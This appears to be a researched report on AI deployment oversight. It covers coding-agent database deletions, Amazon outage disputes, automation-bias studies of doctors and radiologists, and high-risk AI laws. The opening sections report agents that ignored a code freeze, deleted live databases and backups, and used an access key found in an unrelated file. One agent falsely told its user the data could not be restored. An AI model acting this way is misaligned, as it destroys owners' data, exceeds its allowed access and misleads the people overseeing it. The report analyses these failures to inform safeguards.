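In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using an AI agent from Replit to build an application without a professional developer. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr's account says he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

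The warnings failed because the agent still had permission to change the live data. Replit used one database for both development and the finished application, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent also told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that the planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze.

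Separating the databases is a much stronger control than giving the agent an instruction. An agent that obeyed an instruction 99.9% of the time would still break it ten times in 10,000 tasks, whereas an agent without access to live data can't delete it even when it ignores its instructions. But the separation is not complete. According to Replit's documentation, when a user publishes an application, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database also apply to the live one, including deleted tables and columns. A user who publishes such a change without checking it could therefore still lose live data.

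Other companies had similar failures after the Replit case had made the danger widely known. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes two of them:

- In February 2026, an agent was moving the systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community, to new infrastructure. It ran a command to delete infrastructure while relying on an out-of-date record of what was there, and so deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, found another copy a day later.
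- In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS had trouble with a login while working on a test system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held both the live database and its backups. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data from its own copies and then changed its system to delay deletions.

In all three cases, the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived because there was a copy the agent could not reach. Two of the customers had kept their backups where one mistaken command could delete them along with the original, and they were lucky that their suppliers had kept safer copies.

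Nobody was attacking these systems, which seems to be typical. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents from public problem reports and found that the most serious ones happened during ordinary tasks. The collection can't show how often agents fail, but it suggests that companies need to limit agents' permissions even for routine work.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

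AWS had an outage in December 2025. According to Tech Brew (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that it lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused it by "deleting and then recreating" part of the system.

Amazon rejected this account. It said the fault affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It blamed an employee's misconfigured access rights, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. According to a spokesperson quoted in The Stack, Kiro asks for permission before acting by default, but the engineer had broader access than expected.

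Both accounts can be true. The agent may have chosen a destructive action, and the excessive access allowed that action to affect a live service. Amazon responded by making review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it had relied too much on individual engineers. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon's staff had not always got a colleague to review Kiro's work.

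The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents within a week in March 2026. One of them kept customers from checking out for about six hours. According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but someone removed the reference before a meeting to discuss them. The executive in charge acknowledged in a note to staff that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

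Amazon replied that AI tools had played a part in only one of the incidents and that AI-written code had caused none. It said that an engineer in that case had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an out-of-date internal page. If this is right, the AI could not change anything itself, which puts it at level 2 on the Microsoft study's scale. Most of the developers in that study would have considered this level safe, but the AI's mistake still contributed to an outage because the engineer believed it.

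Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV reports that it covered 335 critical systems and required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says that these systems included ordering and payments. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. The denial and the reports could both be true if the reset applied to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

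The reset is the clearest example in this section of a company being stricter where a fault does more damage. But it was temporary, and it began only after the outages. Amazon also bears much of the cost when customers can't place orders, so the case is weak evidence of how companies act when a fault mainly hurts other people.

Gizmodo reports that Amazon had meanwhile pushed Kiro hard and advised employees to use it instead of competitors' tools. The company had also cut about 30,000 office jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. There is no proof that either policy contributed to the outages, but when a company has fewer engineers and more code to review, they have less time to check each other's work.

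### Proofs as a cheaper check

AI can also reduce the work of checking code. Ordinary tests try a program on a limited number of examples, so they can miss an input that makes it fail. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical statement of a rule the program must always follow, such as never reading memory that doesn't belong to it. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code follows the rule for every permitted input, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms each step.

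Until recently, proving code correct was too expensive for almost all software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified program that translates code into instructions for a computer, whose proofs are eight times as long as the program. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI will make verification far more common. Language models can write the proofs, and it doesn't matter if they make things up, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

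In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic did the work with its partner Theorem. Libraries are code that many other programs reuse, so a single proof can protect many users.

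Cheaper checks could reduce the gap between what is best for a deployer and what is best for society. Suppose an automated proof replaced the human review in the first section's example, costing $2 per case instead of $20 and catching 50% of errors instead of 60%. The check would be worthwhile for society when an error cost more than $200, down from $1,667. For a deployer that bears 5% of the loss, the threshold would fall from $33,333 to $4,000. The deployer would then have a financial reason to check many more cases in which other people bear most of the harm.

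A proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. One of the October proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, provided the input is below a set size. It doesn't show whether the library does what its users want. Such proofs would not have saved the databases at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club or PocketOS, because the software correctly carried out commands that the agents should never have been able to give.

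## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Insurers, police forces and hospitals often defend their use of AI in serious decisions by saying that a person checks its output. The protection this gives depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. The expected-cost example in the first section assumed 60%. In experiments, catch rates have ranged from about 20% to almost 90%, depending on the task, the reviewer and the kind of error.

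### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs at least five things to have a good chance of catching errors:

1. Time to examine the case. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, can't have read the patients' records.
2. Independent information. A witness who picks out the person the software matched adds little, because both rely on the same resemblance.
3. The skill to reach a sound judgement without the AI.
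4. The authority to overrule it.
5. No penalty for doing so, such as a missed productivity target.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a list of factors in human oversight that includes the reviewer's self-control and intentions, since a bored or indifferent reviewer may miss errors even with plenty of time and authority.

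### Wrong advice on medical images

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system too readily. They may act on its wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 breast scans looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

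The radiologists never rated the scans without suggestions, so part of the gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. No patient's health depended on the ratings, and real screening software makes far fewer mistakes. The catch rate in practice could therefore be higher, or it could be lower because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

Two other experiments had the same people read the same scans with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one from 2026, in which ten readers judged 60 breast scans alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. The table covers only the scans that the AI got wrong.

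| Readers and the AI's error | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breast scans, AI missed a cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Breast scans, AI raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |
| Brain scans, false alarm, inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% |
| Brain scans, false alarm, moderately experienced readers | 60% | 47% |
| Brain scans, false alarm, very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |

Most worryingly, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they worked without it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these scans slightly less closely with the AI. A radiologist who assumes a scan is clear because the AI hasn't marked it is no longer checking it independently.

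But the AI's false alarms on breast scans made readers more accurate. The AI was wrong about all of these scans, so readers using it did better on them than either did alone. One reason may be that the software also scored how suspicious each spot was, and a low score may have reassured readers that an odd-looking spot was harmless. On one healthy woman's scan, it marked three spots and scored them at only 10–35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged this scan alone, but only two did so with the AI.

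Both studies are small, and the breast-scan study used a selected set of scans on which the AI often failed. Experience clearly helps but isn't a reliable safeguard, since even the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment followed bad advice more than half the time.

### Doctors and language models

A language model gives a diagnosis and reasons for it, which may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

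The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

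The course didn't prevent automation bias in the trial, but it may have reduced it. The trial couldn't test this because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, which measured how 223 health professionals performed with and without advice. In that study, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

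Reviewers also miss errors in advice they believe came from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice misled them about equally in both cases.

### When AI helps the reviewer

Good results are most common where the doctor can check the AI's output quickly. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI and raised no more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a trial of 685 patients having a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. In both trials, the doctor could check the AI by looking at the spot it marked, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes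 much the same reasoning as making one. The review suggests that this difference is why AI helps more with images, though no trial has tested this directly.

Reviewers can also do well with text if they know what it should say. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of nearly 90%. Doctors who remember the conversation can check the draft against their own memory. Omissions were harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

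How doctors and AI work together also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 other doctors on the same cases. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed their agreements and disagreements and critiqued each suggested diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they saw it second, compared with 75% without AI.

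When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. This is good evidence that a structured process helps doctors use sound advice. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would catch bad advice, because the AI scored about 90% alone, so a doctor who copied all its answers would have done very well.

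Doctors seem to defer more when they see the AI's answer before forming their own, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. That did no visible harm in Everett's trial, where the AI was usually right, but it would lead them to catch fewer of the AI's errors. If the doctor goes first and the AI sees the doctor's answer, the AI becomes a poorer check because it tends to repeat that answer. In a sample of cases from the same trial, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it hadn't.

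Doctors may also rely on AI less with real patients than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. But this doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake, since they may have largely ignored the chatbot.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who always works with AI may get worse at working without it, and so gradually catch fewer errors. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

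The fall was statistically significant, but AI may not have caused it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning that other factors could have influenced the result. For example, the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm, across 5,013 colonoscopies done before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

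| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. A small loss of skill is still possible, but for experienced doctors the trial's confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. Beginners may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results among trainees who had learned with AI, although it studied only six doctors.

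The colonoscopy studies don't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill. They also cover only a few months or years, and doctors who trained before AI may keep skills that later doctors never learn.

### Green's case against oversight rules

A rule that merely requires a reviewer may do harm, even if some reviewers catch errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

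An organisation can satisfy the first kind of rule by having someone approve the software's output without checking it. Giving reviewers discretion doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In several parts of the US, judges often detained people who had been recommended for release based on their risk scores, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the documents defined "meaningful" involvement. Some recommended explaining the software's reasoning to the reviewer, but experiments have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

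Green adds that human review can make a bad tool look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning, since a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes can be unjust. If the court didn't trust the score, it should have questioned its use instead of relying on judges to correct it.

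Review can also shift blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who use it. After Detroit's first known wrongful arrest from a face match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had made serious mistakes, but the department's leaders had chosen to use software that the chief considered unreliable. Having a reviewer means that the vendor and the deployer bear less of the loss from an error, so they have less reason to improve the tool or stop using it.

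Green therefore wants public agencies to prove that human review works before they adopt a tool. They would test the review in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool. They would then publish the results and seek democratic approval. After adoption, they would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

The evidence for Green's first claim, that people generally can't oversee algorithms, is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He mentions that child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania corrected many of an algorithm's errors. A judge who overrules a risk score may know something relevant that the score leaves out, so not every override is a mistake. Most studies of human review use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), so they may not show how well people review AI at work. Green's demand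 for evidence still holds, because if the catch rate varies from 20% to 90%, an agency has more reason to measure its own.

Green also argues that even perfect review would not justify some tools, such as police face recognition, because they would violate people's rights no matter how accurate they were. This objection doesn't apply to a sepsis alert, where the main concern is whether it works.

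### Designing and testing review

Better design can make reviewers more accurate. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained in AI. As in the 2025 trial, the doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three other language models produced these ratings.

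Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the general warning or the ratings helped more. It may also overstate the benefit, because other models can probably spot an error inserted by researchers more easily than a natural error that those models would also make. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and the doctor might trust the wrong answer even more.

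Planted errors can also measure how often reviewers catch mistakes in everyday work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for scientific work: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, insert one known error, and compare the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit request to look for errors. It notes that the method needs further testing before it is used in patient care. An insurer could similarly add wrong refusals to its reviewers' files and remove them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for such errors would probably be between about 20% and 40%.

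If errors were planted to test whether reviewers catch them, they would have to resemble the AI's real errors, and reviewers who know about the test may concentrate harder. The result would still be more informative than how often reviewers overrule the AI, because a reviewer who overrules it in 5% of cases may be correcting its mistakes or adding new ones.

Reviewers need to catch some errors before an AI agent finishes its work. If an agent deletes a database partway through a task, for example, even a perfect review of its final report comes too late to prevent the loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and must supervise it while it runs.

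### If reviewers catch half as many errors

In the first section's example, the AI saved $60 per case and erred in 2% of cases, and each review cost $20. Suppose each error costs $4,000 and the deployer handles 10,000 cases. The AI makes 200 errors and saves $400,000 after the cost of review. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the remaining 80 cost $320,000, and society gains $80,000. If reviewers catch only 30%, the remaining 140 cost $560,000, and society loses $160,000.

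The table shows the best choice for society at each catch rate. The lower half assumes that staff working without AI make errors in 1% of cases, rather than in none.

| Best choice | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff alone make no errors** | | |
| AI without review | Error costs up to $1,667 | Up to $3,000 |
| AI with review | $1,667 to $5,000 | Never |
| No AI | Above $5,000 | Above $3,000 |
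| **Staff alone err in 1% of cases** | | |
| AI without review | Up to $1,667 | Up to $3,333 |
| AI with review | Any cost above $1,667 | $3,333 to $10,000 |
| No AI | Never | Above $10,000 |

In the upper half, reviewed AI is never the best choice once the catch rate is halved. When staff alone make no errors, review can be the best choice only if *d*, the catch rate, exceeds *c*/*s*, the cost of a review divided by what the AI saves, which here is $20/$60, or 33%. At lower catch rates, errors expensive enough to justify review also make using the AI worse than leaving the work to staff alone.

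The lower half is more realistic, and the catch rate matters most there when errors are severe. If reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors, errors remain in 0.8% of cases. That is fewer than staff make alone, so the case for using the AI gets stronger as errors become more costly. If reviewers catch only 30%, errors remain in 1.4% of cases, and the deployer should stop using the AI when an error costs more than $10,000. A hospital that assumed a 60% catch rate without measuring it could therefore adopt the AI for its most dangerous decisions when its reviewers catch too few errors to justify using it there.

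These sums also assume that reviewers never overrule a correct output. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), good oversight must reduce the risks that people introduce when they intervene. If reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the AI's correct outputs, they would add about 98 errors in 10,000 cases. At a catch rate of 60%, they would remove 120 errors, more than they added. At 30%, they would remove only 60, so the deployer would be paying $200,000 for reviews that left it with more errors than with no review.

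## Do laws that label AI high-risk change what organisations do?

Few organisations will test their software, or the people who review its output, if errors do them little harm. Several governments have therefore passed laws that label certain uses of AI high-risk and attach duties to them. So far, these laws have made organisations disclose more about their AI, but there is much less evidence that organisations test more as a result. Most of the laws let organisations decide for themselves whether their systems count as high-risk. Lawmakers have also postponed or repealed some of the strictest duties before they took effect.

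### How the label works

Laws that label AI high-risk usually list sensitive uses, attach duties to them, and exempt systems that can do little harm. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed example. Its main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers eight areas: biometrics such as face recognition, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A separate category covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

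Most of the Act's duties fall on the vendor, which must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, make the system accurate enough for its purpose and design it so that people can oversee it. For most uses in Annex III, the vendor certifies its own compliance without an outside inspection. The deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and appoint competent people to oversee it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. But the Act does not generally require deployers to test the system on their own cases.

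A use on the list escapes the high-risk label if the system poses no significant risk because it only does one of four minor tasks:

1. A narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
2. Improving something a person has already done, such as the wording of a letter.
3. Looking for patterns or inconsistencies in past decisions, without replacing the human judgement behind them.
4. Preparing for a decision, for example by translating files.

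The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while software that only files applications under the right vacancy probably isn't. A tool that summarises CVs for a recruiter is harder to classify. The vendor could call this preparatory work, but an applicant may miss out on the job if the summary leaves out a qualification.

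The vendor decides whether the exception applies, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for these reasons and can fine a vendor that misclassified a system to avoid the duties. Suppose compliance would cost €300,000 and the fine would be €5 million. A vendor that cared only about money would comply only if it thought it had more than a 6% chance of getting caught. Honest self-classification therefore depends heavily on enforcement, which the EU cannot demonstrate until the high-risk duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

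### Canada's four levels

Canada has more experience with a graded scheme. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire about the decision, the data, and the effects on people's rights, health and income, including how long those effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, and the department must publish the result.

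| Level | Likely effects | Expert review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small, brief and reversible | Not required | Software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Required | Software |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Required | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Required | A person |

The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. Testing and human control both increase with severity, so these rules come close to a legal definition of proportionate deployment.

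However, the scoring lets a department avoid the requirement for a human decision by having other safeguards, even if nobody has tested whether they work. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system that scores 55%, just inside level III, would drop to about 47%, which is level II, where the software may make the final decision.

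The immigration department rated its system for sorting visitor-visa applications at level II. The software can find routine applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. This limit is sensible because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant more than a wrongful approval does. But the department both designed and scored the system, so its rating is weak evidence that the directive led to the limit.

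It is also hard to tell how widely departments follow the directive. In late 2025, the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems, while departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. Many of the registered systems may not need an assessment, because they are still experiments or don't affect decisions about people. Policy Options' *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as examples of what can go wrong when automated services lack human judgement.

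### California's missing systems

California has tested self-classification more directly, by asking its agencies twice to report their high-risk systems. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk system that state agencies use or plan to use. A system is high-risk if it makes or helps to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice. In the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported such a system.

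That answer was wrong. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, the prison system had used COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, for at least a decade, and the state's employment department had used fraud-detection software that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, one in development and one that a university had dropped. The legal definition was the same, but the department checked the replies more thoroughly and questioned agencies in meetings. This suggests that self-classification works better when somebody checks the answers.

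The department's checks were still much less likely to find high-risk systems that agencies had failed to report than systems wrongly reported as high-risk. The department says it interviewed the agencies that reported high-risk systems, and six of them then withdrew their entries with its agreement. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, such as those of software for traffic research and for detecting cyberattacks. But the department would not have interviewed an agency that wrongly reported having no high-risk systems.

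The 2026 inventory also gives a rare opportunity to compare testing with severity, because agencies had to describe their safeguards.

| What the system does | Possible harm from an error | Accuracy checks that the agency listed |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses prisoners' needs (COMPAS) | The wrong rehabilitation programme | Periodic studies by independent researchers |
| Predicts felony arrests after release | Exclusion from a re-entry programme, or stricter parole | Comparison with a university's own calculations |
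| Detects fraud in unemployment claims | Delay or loss of benefits | Monitoring of false positives and case outcomes, with the vendor |
| Flags cheating in exams or AI-written essays | A false accusation against a student | None |
| Checks cannabis packaging (in development) | A wrong warning to a business | Comparison with inspectors on hundreds of images |

The prison tools have independent checks, as we would expect if testing rose with severity. But the cannabis regulator listed more accuracy testing for its packaging checker than California State University did for software that could lead to a student's punishment. The university acknowledged studies in which AI-writing detectors produced false positives, especially for non-native English speakers. But it requires a person to review flagged essays before any punishment, and students can appeal.

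The inventory can't show that the law caused any of this testing. Agencies must describe their systems in it, and some of the tools were in use years before the law passed. The university may also have done tests that it didn't list.

### Waivers and unfinished duties in Washington

US federal agencies have stronger duties on paper. Under a White House budget office memo from April 2025, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any system that fell short.

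The memo also gives agencies several ways to avoid these duties. An agency can decide that a particular use on the memo's list is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive a duty that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Limited pilots are exempt. Some flexibility is reasonable, because an emergency service shouldn't have to switch off a useful tool because paperwork is late. Agencies must also report their waivers and publish summaries, which makes a waiver easier to question than a duty the agency quietly neglects, but the officials who grant waivers work for the agency that wants to use the system.

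An agency can classify an AI system as high-impact and still use it without a completed impact assessment. Immigration officers use a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. In its inventory published in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security classified the app as high-impact and already deployed. But according to the entry for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the monitoring procedures were still in development and the impact assessment had not been completed. The memo calls for that assessment before deployment, although the agency still had until April to bring its systems into line. A false match could lead to someone's detention, so proportionate deployment would require completing these checks first.

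Federal inventories have also been unreliable. In December 2023, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 15 of the 20 it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate data. A state audit also criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That record could reflect better reporting, more AI or both.

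### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

New York City's Local Law 144 also covers private employers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

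In a larger search for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues also found little. Their student investigators examined the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had one. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications.

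These figures look like mass disobedience, but they can't establish it. An employer without a published audit may be in any of five situations:

- It uses a tool that the law covers and is breaking the law.
- It uses no automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but gives it too little influence for the law to apply.
- It has stopped using the tool.
- It has published an audit that the researchers couldn't find.

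Outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate from the 18 audits because they don't know how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. The rate would be 90% if only 20 did, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer obeyed or broke the law. An employer that uses software to manage applications may not be using a covered tool, since some of that software only stores CVs.

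New York City was poorly equipped to detect violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

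The gap suggests that employers could ignore the law at little risk, although potential cases are not proven violations and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most when employers neither disclosed their AI nor published an audit. Applicants can't easily complain about such employers because they often don't know that software screened them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to make changes. The most useful change would be to choose employers at random and require them to show which tools they use and how much weight they give to the results.

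### Retreat before the rules began

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. It would have required vendors and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' impact every year. Colorado later delayed the start date from February to June 2026. The AI company x.AI challenged the law in federal court, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

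Colorado's governor signed the replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It will take effect in January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires organisations to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law therefore does more to help people discover errors than to make anyone look for them beforehand.

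One new provision could make companies bear more of the cost of their own mistakes. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law cancels contract terms that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools. For example, a vendor of hiring software could no longer make its customers pay for discrimination the vendor caused. This may give vendors more reason to test their software than an annual form would have.

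The EU also postponed its high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers separated the change from a larger package and passed it quickly so that it would take effect before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

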